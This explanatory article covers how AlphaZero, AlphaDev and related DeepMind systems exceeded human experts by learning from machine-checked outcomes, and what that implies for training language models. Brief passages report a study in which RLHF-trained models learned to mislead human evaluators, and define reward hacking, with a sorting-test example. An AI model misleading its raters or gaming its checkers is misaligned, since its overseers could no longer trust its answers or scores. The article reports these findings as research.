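# Game and search systems that surpassed human experts by checking outcomes, and what they imply for training language models

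## Human judgment and checked outcomes as training signals

A machine learning system learns from a training signal, which is information about which of its outputs were good. In most systems, that information comes from people, who supply examples to copy or grade what the system produces. A smaller group of systems, most of them from the AI company Google DeepMind, has used results that a machine could check. AlphaZero played board games against itself and learned from the result of each game. AlphaDev assembled short sorting programs, and a computer tested each one for correctness and speed. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses language models, rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score well on evaluation code. No person graded the individual attempts, yet these systems produced play, programs and mathematical constructions that surpassed the best work of human experts.

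A system's supervisors are the people whose knowledge or judgment goes into training it or grading its work. Developers want to train language models to do things that no supervisor can do, and the DeepMind systems are an obvious precedent. Do these cases show that training can make an AI better than its supervisors, and if so, at which tasks?

### One move under three training signals

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*, about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

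A program trained to copy human players would almost never play Move 37. According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. A program trained on the commentators' first ratings would learn to avoid the move. A program trained only on final results would receive a win, and training would make AlphaGo's moves in that game, including Move 37, slightly more likely in future. One win is weak evidence that any particular move was good, because a player can win despite a bad move. But over many thousands of games, helpful moves appear more often on the winning side, so the program can learn to favor them without anyone labeling them.

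### What copying can and cannot reach

Every large language model begins by copying. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word of human text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what this implies in an idealised setting. Suppose that $k$ experts answer questions, that each answer in the data comes from one of them at random, and that a model learns to reproduce the data perfectly. The model's answers then follow the average of the experts' distributions:

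$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. If $R$ is the average score that a set of answers earns, the model's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

So a perfect mimic never beats the best expert, but a model can do so simply by giving its single most probable answer every time, instead of drawing answers in proportion to their probability (low-temperature sampling). Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and scatters the other 60% evenly over six weaker moves. A faithful copy also plays the best move 40% of the time, but a copy that always picks its most probable move plays the best one every time, because it is in effect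 taking a vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training models to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players below a rating limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at very low temperature. A model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its sources, and the researchers link this to a less diverse set of games. A rating of 1500 is also modest. On the same scale, they rated the chess program Stockfish at about 1550 at the weakest setting they tested.

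*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides majority voting that a model trained to imitate its sources can outperform them. The model can learn which source to follow on which topic, as when lawyers write most of the text about law, and it can combine facts that no single source knew all of. In experiments with simulated experts writing about a fictional world, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts and made independent errors about the rest.

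These results only slightly weaken the claim that imitation can never exceed its sources, because in every case the data already contained the right answer or its parts. By contrast, human players agreed in not choosing Move 37, so a vote among them would have rejected it. It is less clear how far a model can get by recombining what people already know, since Abreu and colleagues tested chains of only two facts.

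### What ratings add

People who rate answers must be able to recognise a good one, but they need not be able to produce it. The standard way to train language models on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the resulting reward as at best a proxy for the real objective.

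When people rate a system's actions instead of demonstrating them, its performance is limited by what they can recognise as good rather than by what they can do themselves. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to "human prejudgement", their term for experts judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and Silver led the AlphaZero work, but their essay is a manifesto and reports no new experiment. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol illustrates the problem, because expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake and might have rated it poorly.

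Experiments suggest that training on ratings can also make the raters less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after such training. Human approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely rose. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers substantially more often. Training instead on a reward that represented actual correctness did improve correctness, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the training signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

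### What checking outcomes changes

An outcome signal is a reward that a machine computes from the result of an attempt, such as a win, a passed test or a measured running time. The program or rule that computes it is the checker, also called an evaluator or a verifier. Supervisors still choose the task and write the checker, but they do not have to know how to do the task well or be able to recognise a good attempt.

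Checking outcomes helps most with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, chose their problems for that property. In their system, FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and a checker scores what the programs produce. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find as many lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2 as possible, all of the same length, such that no three different lists add up to zero in every position. (Sums wrap around at 3, so 1 + 2 counts as 0.) For lists of length eight, FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any previously known. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, but a computer can confirm this one in almost no time and without human judgment. For each of the 130,816 pairs of lists in the set, it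 works out the one list that would complete a zero sum and makes sure that list is not in the set.

Silver and Sutton define checked outcomes a little more broadly. They would include a person's report of how a cake tasted after eating it, because the report measures a consequence, but not an expert's judgment based only on the recipe. The DeepMind systems rely on the narrower kind of signal, in which a machine measures the outcome.

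A checker can give a high score to an attempt that does not do what the designers wanted, an error called a false acceptance. For example, if a programmer tests sorting routines only on lists that are already in order, a routine that does nothing passes every test. If search or training finds such cases and settles on them, the result is checker exploitation, also known as reward hacking. With an outcome signal, a system is therefore not restricted by the limits of its raters, but it is optimized for whatever the rule actually measures.

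### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games, describes it as a loop. In a given state, such as a board position, the system takes an action, such as a move, which leads to a new state and perhaps a reward. In chess or Go, the reward is typically 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it comes only when the game ends.

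Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo rely mainly on two quantities, a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives the probability that the system will take each action in a given state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. The value estimate predicts the final outcome from the current position. A game can last a hundred moves or more, and without this estimate the system couldn't tell whether it was doing well until the end. AlphaGo had a separate neural network for each quantity. Google DeepMind describes one as selecting the next move and the other as predicting the winner.

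Tree search means looking ahead at possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In a game as small as noughts and crosses, a computer can follow every line of play to its end and work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Chess and Go are much too large for that. A program can follow only some lines, and only part of the way, so it uses the policy to decide which moves to examine and the value estimate to judge the positions where it stops. In self-play, a system also generates its own training games by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself.

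Reinforcement learning can use rewards based on human judgment or on checked outcomes. RLHF takes its reward from a model of human raters' preferences, while verifiable-reward training checks the language model's answers, for instance in mathematics and code. Lambert describes imitation of human examples, preference ratings and verifiable rewards as successive parts of the same training process, so it is hard to tell which signal produced a given ability in a finished model. Some systems use checked outcomes without training the model on them. In FunSearch, the language model stays fixed, and the scores only determine which programs it is given to improve next.

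### The systems in order

AlphaGo learned first from human expert games and then from self-play, and it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from 2017, learned without human games. In 2022 AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, and Google DeepMind (2022) reported that it started without any knowledge of existing methods. AlphaDev followed in June 2023, FunSearch in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

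### Three ways to exceed human experts

People say that all of these systems went "beyond human experts", but the phrase covers three different achievements.

One way to surpass human experts is to beat the best of them head to head, as AlphaGo did when it won four games to one against Lee Sedol. The evidence for AlphaZero is less direct, because *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports matches against other programs, not against people. It is still safe to infer that AlphaZero surpassed human players in chess, where a computer had beaten the world champion in 1997 and programs had kept improving for two decades.

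Another is improving on the best published result. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 machine instructions, one fewer than the best human-designed routine. FunSearch's 512 lists and the new way to multiply matrices that Hassabis credits to AlphaEvolve are also examples. Such a record shows only that nobody had published anything better, so how impressive it is depends on how hard people had tried. Experts may still be able to understand the result. The instruction that AlphaDev removed repeated work that an earlier step had already done, and a programmer can follow the explanation in a few minutes.

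The most demanding achievement is work that experts cannot evaluate by looking at it, and the best evidence for this comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, picked out ideas that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and gave four top grandmasters positions in which those ideas applied. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 0% to 38% of the positions at first, and in 42% to 58% of a fresh set after studying its calculations. In one line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces and then simply went on developing its other pieces, against one of the first principles a chess student learns.

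The study is small, with 36 to 48 positions per player, and a correct answer meant one that agreed with AlphaZero. The grandmasters missed most of the moves at first, but their comments show that they could often understand a move once they saw the continuation. So AlphaZero's play is beyond what experts find unaided, but it is less clear that it is beyond what they can judge with help.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a possible "post-comprehension regime" for language models, in which people can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or assess a whole solution. They think people could still judge narrow claims, such as whether one step of a fifty-page proof follows from the step before. Formal checking by machine would help, in their view, but someone would still have to confirm that the machine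 was given the intended problem.

This distinction affects what we can conclude about human supervisors from each case. Experts can confirm and, at least in part, explain AlphaDev's routine and FunSearch's cap set. For work like that, ratings from patient experts might in principle have served as the signal, but the checker could score far more attempts. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model, more than any panel would read. More patience would not have helped where experts would have rated a good attempt poorly, as the commentators first did with Move 37.

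## AlphaZero and the win/loss signal

AlphaZero was the last in a series of DeepMind programs that relied less and less on human games.

### From human games to self-play

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the first AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then trained it further on the results of games against earlier versions of itself.

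Human games were a poor source for training the value network. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games ended and did much worse on games it hadn't seen. The team solved this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Plaat recalls that specialists had thought play at this level was at least ten years away. AlphaGo still depended on human play. When it looked ahead, it picked candidate moves with the network that imitated people, because this worked better than the stronger network trained on results. Silver and colleagues suggest the reason is that human players consider a more varied set of promising moves.

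Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero from random play and trained it only on its own games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned first from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the gain to the program no longer being limited by human knowledge. The scores alone cannot establish this, because the team had also improved the network's design. Separating the two causes requires a controlled comparison of human and self-play training.

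AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It no longer uses a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, and its network predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi games can be drawn. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network could generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero drops this check and continually updates a single network, always using the latest version to generate training games.

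### How the search chooses moves

AlphaZero learns by playing games against itself, using tree search to choose each move. Training then adjusts a neural network to predict both the search's choices and the results of the games, and the updated network guides the search in the next games.

The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things, a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ (the policy) and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 (the value estimate):

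$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. They start out random, so at first neither output is any use.

Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the value to a running average for every move on the path that led there, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the line reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

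At every position along the way, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest score, according to a formula that AlphaZero took over from AlphaGo Zero:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$ from position $s$, and it starts at 0. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. A move scores well if it has turned out well so far, or if the network rates it as likely and the search has seldom tried it.

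### A selection step in numbers

Suppose that $c$ is 1.5. This is realistic, since $c$ starts at 1.25 in the published settings, which AlphaZero co-author Matthew Lai posted in *Alphazero news* (2018), a computer-chess forum discussion. Suppose also that the search has made 32 visits from the current position. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has visited it 30 times, with an average value of 0.10. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but its two visits averaged 0.30.

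$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{32}}{31} \approx 0.26$$

$$\text{B: } 0.30 + 1.5 \times 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{32}}{3} \approx 0.58$$

The next simulation therefore explores B. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over thirty other legal moves, all unvisited, each scores only about 0.08.

If the averages stayed the same, the next 33 simulations would also go to B before A got another visit. After 800 simulations, B would have roughly 650 visits, A about 120, and the other moves one each. In a real search, the averages change as the program looks further ahead. If five more visits revealed a strong reply to B and lowered its average to 0.05, B would score 0.16 and A 0.28, so the search would return to A.

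When the search ends, AlphaZero turns the visit counts into probabilities, which form the training target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

In the example, the network had given B a probability of 0.1, but B's target is about 0.81. Training moves the network toward the target, so B starts with a higher probability in similar positions and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to the target probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

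Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out mathematically what the visit counts represent. The shares of visits come close to the distribution $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{|A| + N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $y$ departs from the network's probabilities. The sum favors moves that did well in the search, and the KL term is a penalty for disagreeing with the network. The weight of this penalty, $\lambda_N$, shrinks as the search goes on. In the example, which has 32 legal moves, it falls from 0.13 after 32 visits to 0.05 after 800. This is why a long enough search can overrule the network's first guess.

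That only works for moves that the search tries at least once. AlphaGo estimated a probability of one in ten thousand that a human would choose Move 37. After 800 simulations, a move with that probability would have a bonus of only about 0.004, and almost any move with a positive average would beat it. During self-play, AlphaZero therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of one quarter. The search then explores a few unlikely moves and soon abandons any that turn out badly.

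*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero's estimates evidently were, since its trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of the time.

### Learning from the finished game

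At the end of a game, the program applies the rules to the final position and records the result $z$ (+1, 0 or −1) from the point of view of the player to move. Every position in the game becomes a training example consisting of the position, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \kappa \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

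The term $(z - v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player, the error is 0.64 if that player won and 1.44 if they lost. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. In the example with moves A and B, it is about 2.1 before training and would fall to about 0.7 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, in which $\kappa$ is a small constant, discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training data.

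In this loss, the result $z$ directly trains only the value estimate. The first AlphaGo made a move more or less likely depending on whether the game was won, but AlphaZero trains its policy to match the search, whoever wins. A good move can therefore become more likely even if the game was lost. The results affect the policy indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide which moves the search visits most. Each game also provides far more training signal this way, because a chess game has only one result but the search produces a full set of target probabilities for every position in it.

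Early in training, the value estimates are close to useless, and the most reliable information comes from positions near the end of a game, where simulations can reach an actual win or loss. Once the network can judge those positions, the search can use its estimates to judge slightly earlier ones. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the program, so the two sides stay equally strong and even a small improvement can change who wins. A beginner that only ever played a champion would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results about which of its moves were better.

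Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero's play developed over its training games. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of basic concepts such as territory and influence, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles going on at once. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn, much later in its training than human players do.

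### Training scale

AlphaZero's designers trained a separate network for each game, with almost the same settings. Silver and colleagues reported in the 2017 preprint that training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 64 to train the networks. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours, the shogi version 24 million in 12 hours and the Go version 21 million in 34 hours.

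In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. The training was this fast because it used many chips at once. One chip would have needed about five years to play the games from the full nine-hour run, and a person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play all 44 million. Learning from results alone worked in these games partly because a computer can play and score them so quickly.

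The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes new training runs with the same number of steps. Training again took about nine hours for chess and 12 hours for shogi, but it took 13 days for Go. Repeated runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

### Match results

The preprint and the full paper report separate matches, played under different conditions.

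| Game and opponent | 2017 preprint: 100 games, one minute per move | 2018 paper: three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's shogi opponent, Elmo, was the 2017 world champion among shogi programs, and its Go opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero lost no games in the preprint's chess match, but the match was less one-sided than that suggests, because 25 of its 28 wins came when it played white and moved first. AlphaZero was clearly better than Stockfish in both chess matches, scoring 64% in the first and 57% in the second, with a draw counted as half a point. The second match was longer,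 and its conditions met some of the objections that chess programmers had raised to the first.

The 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues also reports that AlphaZero won chess matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong library of opening moves, and from set starting positions. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. It still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of the thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo when given a hundredth. These figures suggest that AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing and judging positions better rather than from examining more of them. AlphaZero did not necessarily need less computation overall, because running a neural network on one position takes far more computation than applying a conventional evaluation formula.

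AlphaZero may also benefit from averaging its evaluations over many positions. Silver and colleagues argue in the preprint that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. A conventional chess program calculates as if each side will pick the move with the best evaluation, so a single badly mistaken evaluation can determine its choice.

### A style that surprised experts

In shogi, AlphaZero sometimes moves its king toward the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that this goes against shogi theory and seems to a human player to put AlphaZero in danger. Yet AlphaZero "remains in control of the board", he said in DeepMind's announcement of the full paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*.

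The training signal helps explain how such play could develop. Stockfish's developers wrote king safety and a value for each piece into its evaluation formula, then tuned the weights. AlphaZero's training signal was only the final result of each game, so an exposed king or a missing piece counts against a position only if it leads to more lost games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of AlphaZero's chess games with Natasha Regan, observed that it seems to value material less than other players do, and that it gives up pieces early for advantages that appear only much later.

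Habu and Sadler also selected the sample games that DeepMind published, so their comments probably describe AlphaZero's most striking play rather than its typical play. Much of what AlphaZero learned was conventional. Without seeing any human games, it found the 12 most popular human chess openings and played each of them frequently at some stage of its training.

### What people still supplied

DeepMind describes AlphaZero as having no knowledge of a game beyond its basic rules. That is fair as a description of its strategy, but people still provided a good deal:

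- They wrote exact rules into the program, which determine the legal moves, when a game is over and who has won.
- The rules also gave it a perfect simulator. The search can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, without playing them in a real game.
- They decided how to present a position to the network. In chess the input is a stack of 119 grids, each eight squares by eight, which show where each type of piece stands now and stood in the previous seven positions, along with castling rights and the counts needed for draw rules. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.
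- The network is a design that works well for recognising images, and its structure matches the grid of the board.
- They chose the number of simulations, the exploration constant, the learning rates and the amount of noise, which they adjusted to the typical number of legal moves in each game. For AlphaGo Zero, an automatic procedure had tuned the search settings to improve play, and AlphaZero reused them.
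- They set a maximum length for training games. The published settings stop chess and shogi games after 512 moves and count them as draws.

None of these items specifies which moves are good, but the need for exact rules and a simulator seriously limits where the method applies, because few practical problems come with either. Later work removed the need for the simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero, a successor that learned its own model of each game for the search and matched AlphaZero. MuZero still trained on the true result of every game.

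### Why the rules make a complete checker

A checker is complete for a goal if passing the check and achieving the goal are the same thing. The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, so a program that applies them correctly cannot mistake another position for a checkmate. Tests of a sorting program, by contrast, cover only some of the possible lists, so a faulty program can pass them.

The rules of such a game in fact define more than who has won. In the original AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues describe a game by its legal moves, a function $f(s,a)$ that gives the position after move $a$, and a reward that is zero until the game ends. These are enough to fix the value of every position under perfect play:

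$$v^*(s) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_a \left[-v^*(f(s,a))\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The minus sign appears because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. This definition uses no human judgment. A computer cannot calculate $v^*$ in full for chess, because a typical position has about 35 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 80 moves, which gives roughly $10^{123}$ possible sequences. But it can score any finished game immediately, and AlphaZero's value estimate is meant to approximate $v^*$ from many such scores.

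The designers still had to decide what counts as a result. The scoring methods people use in Go are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final board, although its official matches used Chinese rules. The limit on game length is another small departure from the usual rules, since it can turn a winning position into a draw.

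To save computation, AlphaGo Zero also resigned training games it judged to be clearly lost. Those games were decided by the program's own estimate rather than by the rules, so training on them could have reinforced a mistaken estimate. To guard against this, the team played 10% of games to the end and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won.

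The win/loss signal measures only the result of a game, not whether a move is instructive or whether a person could understand it. It also scores only the games that are played. If self-play rarely reaches some type of position, the program's value estimate for it can be badly wrong even though every recorded result was correct. Opponents have since beaten very strong Go programs by steering them into such positions.

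## AlphaDev and benchmarked sorting routines

AlphaDev used AlphaZero's method to write programs instead of playing board games. Programming has no built-in rule for winning, so Mankowitz and colleagues scored each program on whether it gave the right output on a set of test inputs and how quickly it ran. For some tasks, the correctness test can be as dependable as the rules of chess, but measurements of running time always contain some noise.

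### Why very short sorts matter

A routine for sorting a long list usually splits it into smaller and smaller parts and calls a special routine for the smallest ones. One widely used example is the sorting function in the C++ library of LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building software. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022), an account by a Google engineer who helped rework the function, reports that it has separate hand-written routines for lists of up to five items. Sorting one long list can call these routines many times, so a tiny saving in each call adds up. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day.

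Programmers write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, the small steps that a processor carries out. AlphaDev worked directly with these instructions. They act on the computer's memory and on registers, which are a few very fast storage slots inside the processor. Four kinds of instruction matter most for sorting:

- A move copies a value from one place to another.
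- A compare checks which of two values is larger and records the answer in a flag.
- A conditional move copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting.
- A jump continues from a different point in the program, usually depending on the flag. Programmers call such a fork a branch.

The best human-designed routines for sorting a fixed number of items are sorting networks, which compare pairs of values in a fixed order and swap them where necessary. They need no branches. Kutenin explains how many instructions they take. The program has to read each of the $n$ numbers from memory and write it back, and each of the $m$ comparisons takes four instructions (a compare, a move that keeps a spare copy, and two conditional moves):

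$$\text{instructions} = 2n + 4m$$

Sorting three numbers takes three comparisons, or 6 + 12 = 18 instructions. Sorting four takes five comparisons and 28 instructions, and sorting five takes nine comparisons and 46 instructions. These were the human benchmarks that AlphaDev had to beat.

### AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues turned programming into a game for one player, which they call AssemblyGame. The state at step $t$ has two parts:

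$$S_t = \langle P_t, Z_t \rangle$$

$P_t$ is the program so far, and $Z_t$ is the contents of the registers and memory after it runs on a set of test inputs. An action appends one instruction to the program. The checker then runs the program on the test inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The reward combines correctness with either a penalty for length or the program's measured running time (latency). The game stops after a limited number of instructions, and AlphaDev wins if the program is correct and fast.

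AlphaZero received no reward until a game was over, whereas AlphaDev receives some during the game. AssemblyGame, the game AlphaDev plays, is still difficult because one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program.

AlphaDev chooses instructions with a neural network and a tree search, much as AlphaZero chooses moves. One part of the network reads the program and another reads the registers and memory. The designers narrowed the choices with a few rules that remove illegal instructions and many programs that differ only trivially. For instance, a program may read each memory location only once and may not make two comparisons in a row. AlphaDev did not start from any existing sorting program, and training took at most two days.

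### How AlphaDev measured speed

A program that finishes in a few billionths of a second is hard to time because other work on the machine can interrupt it, or the processor may have to wait for data. The team therefore timed each program 1,000 times, using 10,000 random inputs each time, for a total of ten million runs per program.

Most such disturbances slow a program down and almost none speed it up, so the team used the fifth percentile of the timings, meaning that only 5% were faster. It spread the timings over 10 machines during training and over 100 for the final comparison with human programs.

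Timing every candidate program would have made training far too slow, so AlphaDev's network estimates correctness and latency separately. It learns to estimate latency from programs the team has timed, and the search uses that estimate instead of timing each program. AlphaDev measured the latency of fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated, which would be fewer than 240 of the roughly 12 million programs in its largest runs. Mankowitz and colleagues found that two separate estimates worked substantially better than one combined estimate.

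For programs without branches, Mankowitz and colleagues could count instructions instead of measuring latency. Every instruction in such a program runs every time, so a longer program normally takes longer. In their tests, the correlation between length and latency was between 0.98 and 1.00 for routines that sort lists of a fixed length, from three to seven numbers.

This link between program length and running time can fail in programs with branches, which run only some of their instructions on a given input. The processor also predicts which way each branch will go and discards work when the prediction is wrong. The team measured the correlation between program length and running time on routines that accept any list up to a maximum size, which need branches to handle the different sizes. It was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five. In the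 last case, longer programs tended to be faster, so a reward for short programs would have pushed AlphaDev toward slower ones.

A task from a programming competition shows the same thing. AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human program had 13, but AlphaDev's ran about 12% faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's routine for three numbers saves one instruction through a shortcut that the team calls the swap move. A standard network first puts the second and third numbers in order. Call the numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$ at that point, so that $B \le C$. The rest of the network then has to produce three outputs:

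$$\min(A,B,C), \qquad \max(\min(A,C),B), \qquad \max(A,C)$$

Since $B$ is no larger than $C$, the smallest of the three numbers is either $A$ or $B$, so the first output can be $\min(A,B)$. For $A=3$, $B=1$ and $C=2$, the outputs are $\min(3,1)=1$, $\max(\min(3,2),1)=2$ and $\max(3,2)=3$, which is the correct order.

Kutenin lists the instructions for this part of the network. In the table below, X, Y and Z start with the values of $A$, $B$ and $C$, and T is a spare register. Each entry gives the contents of X, Y, Z and T after the step.

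| Step | Instruction | Original | With the swap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy Z to T | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 2 |
| 2 | Compare X with Z | no change | no change |
| 3 | If X is larger, copy X to Z | 3, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| 4 | If X is smaller, copy X to T | no change | no change |
| 5 | Copy T to X | 2, 1, 3, 2 | left out |
| 6 | Compare T with Y | no change | no change |
| 7 | If Y is no larger than T, copy Y to X | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |
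| 8 | If Y is no larger than T, copy T to Y | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 |

Step 5 is never needed. After step 4, T holds the smaller of $A$ and $C$. If $B$ is no larger than T, step 7 overwrites X anyway. If $B$ is larger than T, so is $C$, which means T holds $A$ and step 5 would only copy $A$ over itself.

The shortcut works only because of the earlier comparison. For $A=3$, $B=2$ and $C=1$, the shortened formulas would give 2, 2, 3, losing the 1. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, say that the swap move "looks like a mistake" and compare it to AlphaGo's Move 37. The resemblance is limited, since a few lines of reasoning prove that the swap move works, and nobody has such a proof for Move 37.

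AlphaDev also found a similar saving, called the copy move, in a sorting network for eight numbers. An earlier step guarantees that one of four values cannot affect a particular minimum, so the program can leave that value out.

### Results against human benchmarks

The lengths and latencies in this table come from separate training runs, one rewarding short programs and the other rewarding fast ones. VarSort3, VarSort4 and VarSort5 sort lists of up to three, four and five numbers, respectively. VarInt decodes numbers stored in a compact format.

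| Routine | AlphaDev's length | Human length | AlphaDev's latency | Human latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – | – |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |
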